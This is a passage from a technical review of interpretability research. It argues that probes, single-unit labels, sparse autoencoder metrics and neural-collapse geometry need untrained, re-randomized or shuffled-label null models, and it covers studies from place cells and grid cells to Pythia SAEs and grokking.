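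The untrained layer did worse on a task that depended more on sentence structure. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layer and 89.7% on the first layer of ELMo. The choice of property therefore matters a lot, since a probe will be able to recover a property from almost any layer if it mostly follows from the word itself.

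*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticized the design of control tasks. Each word always has the same label, so the control task has none of the ambiguity of real language, and no method can beat a lookup table with no learned parameters. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe is good at memorizing words, which is a narrower ability than fitting arbitrary labels.

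The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a randomly initialized model and found that accuracy dropped substantially. Hewitt and Liang also found that one kind of probe scored between 65.2% and 75.7% on the random tags, depending on the layer.

Selectivity is still a standard recommendation, but a high value does not show that a layer learned the property, since the untrained layer had a selectivity of 20.6 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for probes and treats a high value as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, which is too generous if "encodes" implies learning. To attribute the property to training, a study needs control labels to rule out a probe that is memorizing words and an untrained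 copy to rule out information that was already in the input.

### Place, border and head-direction units

Probes combine hundreds of units, but researchers also look for single units with a recognizable function. Neuroscientists have done this for decades in the hippocampus and nearby areas, which are important for navigation. A place cell fires when an animal is in a particular spot, a border cell when it is near a wall, and a head-direction cell when it faces a particular way. These firing patterns suggest that the cells help animals find their way.

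Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cell types in networks designed to recognize objects in photographs rather than to navigate. In a virtual laboratory, they recorded what a simulated animal would see from 289 positions in a square arena, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these 6,936 views to both trained networks and versions with random weights.

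Many units met standard criteria for place, border or head-direction cells. In VGG-16, an image network, they appeared at every depth examined, and most units responded to several properties, often place and direction together. Untrained networks contained such units too. A linear probe trained on views from 30% of the positions and tested on the rest could also recover position, direction and distance to the nearest wall from the activations of every network. Probes on untrained networks did far better than guesses that ignored the image, although they were less accurate on untrained VGG-16 than on the trained version.

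The criteria were quite easy to meet. To count as a place unit, a unit had to respond within a patch of the arena, which could cover anything from 10 pixels to half the floor. Views from neighbouring positions look alike, and random layers produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so a unit that responds at one spot will usually respond nearby. Close to a wall, the wall fills much of the view, so any unit sensitive to its appearance can look like a border cell.

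Next, the researchers ranked the units by how strongly they resembled each cell type, removed the top-ranked ones and refitted the probe. Position decoding hardly changed, even after they removed a large proportion of the most place-like units. Removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. When they instead removed the units with the largest weights in the probe, errors rose more, but position could still be decoded. Information about position was spread across many units and was not concentrated in those that looked like place cells.

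The journal eLife published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer found the argument about cell types convincing, while the other two objected that it claimed too much about brains. One of these two noted that the virtual room's walls had distinctive features, which might make each position unusually easy to identify, and that the corresponding cells in rodents keep working in the dark, where a vision network would have no useful input. Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which respond at regularly spaced points and which the paper did not analyze.

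The third reviewer objected that the units' tuning fell short of the standards neuroscientists apply to real cells. Few of the network's place units were independent of direction, whereas many place cells in the brain are. Many of the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from one angle. The reviewer accepted the networks as a null hypothesis, but wanted a quantitative comparison showing that recordings from brains look no better than the null. The reviewer also noted that the paper did not mention existing experiments that manipulate these cells in animals.

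In a provisional reply, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a null model, not a new theory of the brain. They planned to vary the environment and blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight. They answered the complaint that fitting a decoder had turned the networks into navigation systems by saying that linear decoding is standard practice and also worked on untrained networks.

The third reviewer seems right about brains. Units in a random network can meet loose criteria, which is a reason to tighten the criteria, and real place cells may well pass a stricter test that the random units fail. The finding is more damaging to claims about artificial networks, because people often label a unit on much weaker evidence than a neuroscientist would require.

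The number of units searched also matters. Suppose a unit in a random network has a one in a thousand chance of meeting some criterion. If the units were independent, a layer of 4,096 would contain at least one unit that met it 98% of the time. A report that a network "has a place unit" is therefore almost worthless unless it also includes how many units the researchers searched and how many place units an untrained copy contains.

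The removal experiment shows which units a probe needs, but not whether the network used them. The researchers added the probe, and the networks' own output was the name of an object. A stronger test would remove the place-like units from a network that navigates and check whether it can still navigate.

### Grid cells in networks that track position

Networks trained to keep track of position were the subject of a dispute about grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at points forming a triangular lattice across the floor. Several groups had trained networks on path integration, which means working out your position from your starting point and movements, and had found units with lattice-like activity. They suggested that brains have grid cells because path integration requires them.

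In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task with different designs and settings. Most learned it, with an error below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m across, but few developed grid-like units, even though a single unit above the threshold was enough for a network to count. The share would probably be even lower for arbitrary settings, because the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before.

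Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to output its position. They did not appear when it output coordinates, or when each output unit responded most strongly at one location and less strongly further away, following a bell curve. They appeared only when the target for each output unit had a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

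The mathematics of the month circle explains why. If the similarity between the target outputs at two positions depends only on the displacement between them, the natural patterns are again waves, and the strongest wave tends to win. In one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency k in the target is

α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E² k² / 2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I² k² / 2)

where α_E and σ_E are the height and width of the narrow bump, and α_I and σ_I those of the wide one. Without the second term, the strength is greatest at k = 0, which means no pattern at all. Now let the wide bump be twice as wide as the narrow one and half as tall. The two terms cancel at k = 0, and the strongest wave has a length of about 6.5 σ_E. If the programmer doubles the width of both bumps, this length doubles as well. In the experiments, the spacing of the grids did increase with the width of the target, so it reflected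 a setting that the programmer had chosen.

Even suitable targets often failed to produce grids. Schaeffer and colleagues trained 1,086 networks with a range of targets that should in theory favour grids, and only one network matched the grids produced by the best-known method. Two others with the same settings as that network but different random seeds did not. When the researchers gave the output units several peaks of varying sizes, as real place cells have, the networks still tracked position well but no longer formed grids.

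Sorscher and colleagues, who had developed one of the original models, replied in 2022 that their theory already predicted when grids should appear, and that it predicted none in many of the failed cases. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that this confirmed their point, since grids would then depend on the form of the output and not on path integration alone. They also argued that the theory was only a rough guide to what trained networks do.

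The 11,000 networks seem to settle one narrow point, that learning path integration is not enough to produce grids. Nearly all of the successful networks represented position in some other way. A network's success at a task is therefore weak evidence that it contains the structure people expect.

The gridness score, which measures how lattice-like a unit's responses are, can also produce false positives, such as a high score for a unit with a triangular response that never repeats across the floor. Sorscher and colleagues had earlier argued that the hexagonal patterns in a rival model could not be told apart from smoothed noise. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared their networks with smoothed and thresholded noise. Many networks trained on the supposedly favourable targets scored no better than the noise, or worse.

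### Hidden states in small transformers

With place and grid cells, nobody knows for certain what a network should represent. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by generating the data from a hidden Markov model, a random process with known states. The process moves between four states with fixed probabilities. At each step the current state emits one of six symbols, and an observer sees only the symbols. In the easy version, the first state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time. In the hard version, no state emits any symbol more than 25% of the time, so the symbols reveal little about the state.

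He trained 15 small transformers to predict the next symbol, five at each of three levels of difficulty. All of them predicted almost as well as possible. To predict optimally, an observer must work out how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are called beliefs, and a linear probe recovered them from the activations with R² values of 0.925, 0.849 and 0.777 for the easy, medium and hard versions, where 1 is perfect. On their own, these scores look like good evidence that the transformers had learned to track the hidden states.

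But probes on untrained transformers did about as well. The comparison used the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. In a second analysis, he sorted the activations into four groups, matched the groups to the four states, and counted how often the network moved from one group to another. If the groups correspond to real states, these counts should reproduce the known transition probabilities. Lower numbers are better throughout:

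| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Beliefs, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Beliefs, last four symbols only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Transitions, trained network | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Transitions, untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Transitions, shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

A probe given only the last four symbols, without a network, recovered the beliefs better than probes on either kind of transformer. The beliefs mostly summarized recent input, so a high R² was not evidence of learning.

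The interpretation of the transition results depends heavily on the null model. In the easy version, trained networks scored 0.114 (lower is better) and untrained networks scored 0.120, a difference well within chance (p = 0.32). Abdullah X added the untrained networks in a revision. The original analysis compared the trained networks only with shuffled states, which scored 0.379, and, similarly, with random states. Training showed a clear benefit only in the medium version, where it improved the score from 0.271 to 0.221, with an improvement in all five runs. In the hard version, the trained networks did no better than random states, which scored 0.359.

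He also tested whether the groups affected the output by replacing the activations at one position with activations from another sequence. In the easy version, the predictions barely changed when the replacement came from the same group (a divergence of 0.009), but the divergence was 0.236 when it came from a different group. That gap of 0.227 compares with 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one.

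Some gap would be expected in almost any network, because each group consists of similar activations and swapping them should change little. In a second, more specific intervention, he overwrote the activations with the average for a chosen state and compared the output with the symbols that state emits. In the easy version, using the right state's average cut the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while using a wrong state's average raised it to 0.938. In the hard version, the right and wrong states gave nearly the same divergence, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

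In the easy version, the four groups did not match the states clearly better in trained networks than in untrained ones, yet the trained networks' output depended on those groups roughly as the theory predicted. A trained network can apparently come to use structure that was present before training. A researcher who ran only the untrained control might have dismissed the groups, and one who ran only the interventions might have concluded that training had created them.

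This is a small study, with two-layer networks, artificial data and five random seeds for each level of difficulty. The grouping method was also given the correct number of states, which nobody would know for a real language model. The result at medium difficulty in particular needs repeating on larger networks.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) made an earlier and stronger case for learned structure. It used a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about which state the process is in form a fractal, a pattern with ever finer detail, inside a triangle. A linear map from the activations of a trained transformer reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong one, the map did not reproduce it.

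The shuffled control rules out the possibility that the probe is flexible enough to produce a fractal from any data. But an untrained network can also beat a shuffled control by a wide margin, as the easy transformers show, so the training curve is more informative. Shai and colleagues followed the same network through training and saw the fractal become steadily clearer as the predictions improved. The curve starts from random weights, so it includes the untrained comparison. The fractal may also be a harder target, because its fine detail depends on more than the last few symbols of the sequence.

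## Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In the studies of probes, place units and grid cells, researchers looked for a property they had chosen beforehand. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require them to choose one, and a language model can label the units. This helps people explore large models, but nobody knows in advance which units should be there, so almost any unit with a sensible label can look like a discovery.

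### Training a TopK autoencoder

A common design, the TopK autoencoder, takes one vector of activations x at a time and computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights W_enc determine how strongly each unit responds to x. The TopK step keeps the k strongest responses and sets the rest to zero. The decoder weights W_dec contain one direction per unit. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by that unit's response, plus a constant b_dec. If k is 2 and four units respond with 0.2, 1.5, 0.9 and −0.4, the reconstruction is 1.5 times the second unit's direction plus 0.9 times the third's, plus b_dec.

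Training adjusts both sets of weights to bring x̂ close to x. Since k fixes the number of active units, this design doesn't need a penalty on activity. But units that never make the top k get no training signal, so the design needs a way to revive them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes one. A unit counts as dead after about 10 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) without activating, and an extra term in the training objective trains dead units to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

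The usual measure of success is explained variance:

1 − (average squared distance between x and x̂) / (average squared distance between x and its mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

### Writing and scoring labels

An SAE can have hundreds of thousands of units, too many for people to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline that labels them for about $200 per million units. It records where each unit is active in 10 million tokens of text, then shows a language model 40 passages where the unit is active, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked. The model writes a short description of the unit. For a unit active on phrases like "will return to", "circle back" and "forced to retreat", it described directional movement that often indicates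 a return or reversal.

A language model then uses the label to sort further passages. In the detection test, it judges whether the unit is active anywhere in a passage. In the fuzzing test, each passage has some tokens marked, either tokens on which the unit was active or tokens on which it wasn't, and the model judges whether the marking fits the label. In simulation, an older method, the model predicts how strongly the unit responds at every token. Fuzzing costs less to run than simulation, and its scores agree with simulation scores better than those of the other low-cost tests do.

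The result is often reported as an AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrectly marked one. Suppose the model gives three correctly marked passages ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three incorrectly marked ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The correctly marked passage has the higher rating in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

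These tests check whether a label predicts when a unit is active, but not what the network does with the unit or whether training contributed to it. A unit that responds only to the word "tasks" is very easy to label and should score well in any network. Paulo and colleagues noted a related weakness in fuzzing, where a label that identifies the right tokens but not the right context can still score high, though it tends to do worse on detection.

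### Five versions of the same network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of scoring to networks with random weights. The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, and the newer title puts the blame more squarely on the metrics. The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each size came in five versions:

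| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, same scale as the learned ones |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Random, same scale as the learned ones | Random, same scale as the learned ones |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Noise control | New random numbers at every token | Learned |

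The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on 100 million tokens, with k = 32 and 64 units for each dimension of the activation vector, or 262,144 units for the largest model. They drew 100 units at random from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test a label for each unit.

In the 6.9-billion-weight model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The gap between the trained and random networks was wider in smaller models. Detection results were similar. The random networks' explained variance was also closer to the trained network's than to the noise control's. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text, which the researchers tried at two sizes, did not change this.

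The noise control scored worst, even though it is a trained network. It receives a different vector each time the same word appears, so no label about the text could predict what its units do. The fuzzing score therefore detected whether the activations depended consistently on the words. In random networks they do, even with random embeddings, as long as each token keeps the same embedding throughout.

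One standard metric for SAEs is how much worse a network predicts the next token when researchers replace its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This metric doesn't apply to random networks because they predict text very badly with or without the replacement.

Fuzzing scores also changed little with the quality of the autoencoder. On the 1-billion-weight model, Heap and colleagues tried a tiny SAE with 2 units per activation dimension instead of 64, and only 4 units active at a time. Its reconstructions were clearly worse, but its labels scored about the same.

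These comparisons use averages, so they don't give a false-positive rate for any single label. They also provide little information about rare units. If one unit in fifty reflected something the network had learned, a sample of 100 would contain about two such units, and the average would barely change.

### Which random weights to use

The step 0 checkpoint holds the model's weights before training, so comparing it with the trained model covers everything that training changed, including the overall scale of the weights. Re-randomizing replaces each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which keeps the scale but destroys the arrangement of the weights.

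The re-randomized networks resembled the trained ones more closely than the step 0 networks did, most visibly in the total activity of the SAE units in larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is due to the scale of the weights, which affects how fast activations grow from layer to layer.

Re-randomized weights are a stricter null model than step 0 for claims about learned computation. If a trained network differs from step 0 but not from its re-randomized copy, the size of the weights could explain the difference. Step 0 is the right comparison for claims about what training changed, whatever the cause.

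Keeping the trained embeddings narrows the test further, to what the later layers learned. A circle of months in the embeddings would probably survive the random layers, so testing whether the circle was learned at all requires randomizing the embeddings too.

### Units that respond to one word

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. For each unit, they took the passages where it was most active and worked out what share of its total activity fell on each distinct token. If token t has share p_t, the spread is the entropy of these shares:

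H = −Σ p_t log p_t

A unit active on only one token has an entropy of 0, while a unit equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained networks, entropy rose with depth, so units in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random networks, entropy was mostly lower and did not rise with depth. It was high in every layer of the noise control, so high entropy alone does not show that a unit is meaningful. The trained 6.9-billion-weight model stood out for having a group of units with both high entropy and high label scores. Each of these units responded to many different tokens that a single description could still cover. In the random networks, label scores fell as entropy rose.

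The example units show the same thing. In layer 12 of the step-0 network, one unit responded to "trainers", and the texts that activated it most strongly were about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and Asics shoes. The unit responded to the string of letters regardless of its meaning. In a re-randomized network, a unit in layer 20 responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Its automatic label described people or entities with authority over something, so someone who read only the label might think the network had a concept of authority.

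Trained networks also have single-word units, such as one for "Security" in the first layer. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, because a unit for words ending in "-ing" would respond to many tokens without representing anything abstract. Still, the entropy results show that an average label score can hide a real difference between trained and untrained networks.

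### Where the sparse structure comes from

SAEs work well on data in which each example combines a few items from a long list. Heap and colleagues considered two reasons why random networks might produce such data. Text may already have this structure and random networks may preserve it, or the networks may strengthen or even create it.

For a single matrix multiplication, preservation follows directly. Let z be a long list of numbers, mostly zero, and let the input be x = Dz + noise, where each column of D is the direction of one item. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

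Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same sparse list z generates the new data, and only the directions have changed.

Networks also contain ReLUs, so Heap and colleagues tested small networks with two layers of random weights. The artificial inputs combined 512 directions in a 256-dimensional space, with about five active at a time. SAEs reconstructed these inputs with much sparser activity than they needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Most of that difference disappeared after both kinds of data passed through a random network. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the input was noise, which supports the idea that random networks create some of the structure. Pretrained word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

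The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers, and the two may explain different results. Sparsity created by the network itself could raise explained variance. But a label can predict a unit's activity only if that activity depends on the text, so high label scores require random networks to preserve some information about the words.

Heap and colleagues also concede that the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. Keeping words distinguishable is a simple kind of computation, and the label "responds to the word trainers" is true of that unit. The label becomes a false positive only when someone takes it as evidence that the network learned a concept or uses it to predict text. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

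### An earlier test on one-layer models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had earlier run a similar control in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained an SAE with 4,096 units on a one-layer transformer, and another on a copy in which they had shuffled the entries of every weight matrix. Many units from the shuffled network responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others responded to odd subsets of code or mathematical notation, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the text alone would produce.

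Heap and colleagues cite this study as a case where automatic scores distinguished trained networks from random ones. But the study's appendix reports that the median automatic score was higher for the shuffled network, because so many of its units responded to a single token and were therefore easy to predict. The trained network scored higher only among the remaining units.

Human raters scored the trained network higher, partly because of how the rating scale was designed. Up to three of the 14 points depended on whether a unit's effect on the output matched its label, and raters could not award any of these points to a network with shuffled weights.

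A more useful test compared each unit's label with its effect on the output. A language model used the label to predict which tokens the unit made more likely to come next. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained network and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one. The SAE was trained only on the activations, without access to the weights that turn them into an output, so the text alone could not have produced the agreement between labels and effects in the trained network. A unit labelled "trainers" in a random network would fail this test because its effect on the output is unrelated to trainers.

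### Board games and known answers

The clearest evidence that SAEs can distinguish trained networks from random ones comes from board games. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used transformers trained on lists of moves from chess and Othello. The input didn't include the board, so the networks had to infer the position of each piece from the moves. The researchers could therefore look for specific facts about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", with 768 for chess and 128 for Othello.

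The two measures, coverage and reconstruction, both use the F1 score, which combines how often a unit is right when active with how many of the true cases it detects. Coverage is the F1 score of the best-matching unit for each fact, averaged over all facts. Reconstruction measures how well the units that were right at least 95% of the time on one set of games can be used to fill in the boards of another set.

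| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage scores for random networks are less impressive than they may look, because even a unit that is always active has an F1 score of 0.33 for a fact that is true in 20% of positions. The random score is higher in Othello than in chess, probably because an Othello square often holds a disc of a given colour, while a particular chess piece is rarely on a particular square. The reconstruction measure excludes always-active units, and random networks score close to zero on it.

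Heap and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the data. They argue that meaningful concepts tend to be rare in language, which suits an SAE, while a useful chess concept may come up very often. The data may explain part of the difference, but the scoring seems more important. Karvonen and colleagues fixed the facts in advance and chose ones that a network has to compute from a whole sequence of moves. A language model that writes labels afterwards can describe whatever the unit happens to do. Many units in the trained game networks also responded to surface details such as particular tokens, so automatic labels might well have scored highly on the random game networks too, which would be easy to test.

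According to a second-hand account in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Karvonen and other SAE researchers accepted the results in Heap and colleagues' first version but thought the labelling pipeline explained part of them. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives this view some support, since it found that choices in the pipeline account for most of the variation in label scores.

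### Random autoencoders on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder but not the network, to test whether good scores show that an SAE has found the directions the network uses. Their language models were trained and worked normally, so these experiments are not about failing networks.

The first experiment used artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of units and level of activity. When some directions were much more common than others, as is probably the case in real networks, four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them very common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common,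 TopK recovered 99.9%, but another design, BatchTopK, came close to only three of the 3,200.

An SAE can reconstruct data without the true directions because so many other directions are available. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. That direction alone accounts for about 12% of the vector's squared length, and a good combination of 20 directions can account for much more.

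The researchers then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared these SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a random decoder that stayed fixed during training, so its directions were arbitrary. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each unit. In the third, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

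The probing test uses the single best unit to predict a concept, such as the topic of a news story. The editing test copies unit values from one word to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. It averages two scores, one for changing the target fact and one for leaving the others alone. These are the results for BatchTopK in the middle of Gemma:

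| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automatic labels, the SAE with the restricted decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The paper's conclusion that its baselines match trained SAEs is stronger than its results support. Its main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, but no single baseline does well on all of them. Across three layers in two models, trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. With only three runs of each SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the baselines performed equally well.

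The restricted decoder is also much less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, but turning a direction 37 degrees towards a target at right angles to it raises its cosine with that target to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a restricted direction has practically no chance of lining up fully with a given true one, but partial alignment may be enough to do well on these tests.

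The label scores should also be read cautiously. A label describes when a unit is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder could still learn in both versions with a restricted decoder. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. That is still a lot of plausible labels for units with random triggers, but far fewer than with a trained encoder.

The weakest part of the evaluation seems to be the editing test. An edit that changes nothing gets no credit for the target fact and full credit for leaving other facts alone, so it should score about 0.5. On Llama, one SAE with a random decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 but still scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. The test could hardly distinguish a working autoencoder from a broken one at that layer.

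This supports the paper's more modest conclusion that the standard tests cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful directions. Korznikov and colleagues say they are critiquing evaluation methods, not judging SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each test separately.

Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard test suite that Korznikov and colleagues drew on. He measured how much scores varied when he repeated a test on the same SAE, whether they tracked the truth on artificial data, and whether they distinguished stages of training. Two of the tests failed badly enough that he advises against using them, though neither is in the table above. The others were noisier and less discriminating than researchers had assumed. A gap of 0.03 between a trained SAE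 and a random baseline is therefore weak evidence about whether training helped.

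## Networks that memorize and training runs that do not generalize

Examining an untrained network can reveal whether a pattern existed before training. Even if it did not, the pattern may have nothing to do with the task, because training also produces networks that fit their training examples and fail on new ones.

### Neural collapse with random labels

If training continues after an image classifier has fitted every training image, a regular geometry develops in the last layer of activations before the output scores. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported this in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) and called it neural collapse. Training images of the same class produce nearly identical activations. The average activations for each class, called class means, form the corners of a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far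 apart. With three classes this is an equilateral triangle, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron.

The angles follow from the symmetry. Subtract the overall average from the K class means and scale each of them to length 1. They now add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. If every pair has the same cosine c, then

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, which gives c = −1/(K − 1)

The angle between class means is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. For K classes, this is the largest angle that can separate all K directions from one another.

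In a collapsed network, the last layer's weights for each class also line up with that class's mean, so the network picks the class with the nearest mean. The simplex therefore fits a sensible theory of how to classify images, which is to move the classes as far apart as possible and then choose the closest one. Papyan and his co-authors suggested that collapse also helps networks do well on new images.

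Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, found the same geometry in networks trained on random labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained two kinds of network in several widths. The wide networks fitted all the random labels and collapsed, while the narrower ones fitted fewer labels and collapsed less. Because the labels were random, none of these networks could beat chance on new photographs.

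Zhu and colleagues explained why with a simplified model. It assumes that a large network can give each training image any activations, and it treats those activations as free numbers for training to adjust. The model therefore depends only on the classes and the number of images in each, not on what the images show. For the usual loss with a penalty on large weights, they proved that the simplex is the only best solution and that there are no worse solutions where training could get stuck, whether or not the labels make sense.

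The exact shape depends on the programmer's choices. In *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026) analyzed the same kind of simplified model with a squared-error loss. As they increased the penalty on the constant terms in the last layer, the class means (without subtracting the overall average) changed from a simplex to mutually perpendicular directions. This arrangement resembles the standard code for the labels, which gives each class its own coordinate.

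Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured collapse separately on training images and new ones. Their measure was

(average squared distance from an image to its class mean) / (average squared distance from the class means to the overall mean)

Across five image datasets, this ratio fell close to zero on the training images in many settings, but it never became negligible on new images. Another experiment varied the number of training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more data, new images formed tighter clusters and training images formed looser ones, so the networks with the tightest training clusters generalized worst. This pattern depends partly on when training stops, since Hui and colleagues expect the ratio on training images to reach zero eventually for any amount of data.

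They also point out that networks trained for less than one pass through their data can avoid collapse and still perform as well as networks that collapse. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) concludes from the random-label result that collapse cannot indicate whether a network generalizes. It proposes looking instead at how well the intermediate layers separate the classes.

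A collapsed memorizing network does use its simplex, though. If a researcher moved the activations for a training image from the "cat" corner to the "truck" corner, the network's answer should change to "truck", as the theory predicts. This intervention would therefore support the theory even though the network can only guess on new images. To show that structure is part of a general solution, researchers have to intervene on new examples.

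### What networks learn from randomly labelled images

Training on random labels also gives the weights an orderly form. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that the principal components of the weights line up with those of the images. The labels contain no information, so the order must come from the images. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, which makes the leading components smooth waves, as in the phantom oscillations. Weights that line up with these waves may make it look as if the network has learned to recognize objects.

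Some of what a network learns from random labels is useful. Networks that had trained on them learned a separate set of images faster than networks starting from scratch, even after the researchers accounted for simple effects such as the size of the weights.

A network trained on shuffled labels is a good null model for claims about what a network learned from its labels, but it may still have learned real structure in the input images. If a pattern appears in networks trained on real labels and on shuffled labels, but not in an untrained network, it probably came from the images.

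### A mechanism that forms before accuracy rises

Networks trained on random labels never generalize, but networks trained on modular addition can do so long after they have memorized their training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this late generalization. Nanda and colleagues used their understanding of a fully trained network to study what happened before it generalized.

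Both of their measures use the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.7. The output scores for all pairs of numbers form a 113 × 113 grid, and any such grid can be written as a sum of 12,769 wave patterns.

Restricted loss is the loss measured after setting every pattern to zero except the constant one and the 20 that belong to the five key frequencies. It is low if the rotation mechanism could do the task by itself.

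Excluded loss instead removes the key frequencies, keeps everything else and measures the loss on the training sums. Memorized answers should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing a few should make little difference. Excluded loss is therefore low in a network that has memorized its training sums, and it rises as the network comes to rely on rotation.

| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on training sums | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
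|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

For 8,000 passes, the network relied increasingly on rotation to answer the training sums but still failed on new ones. Nanda and colleagues attribute the later jump in accuracy to weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks the weights. Rotation needs smaller weights than memorizing every answer, so once the network could add by rotation, weight decay removed the memorized answers that had kept rotation from improving accuracy on new sums.

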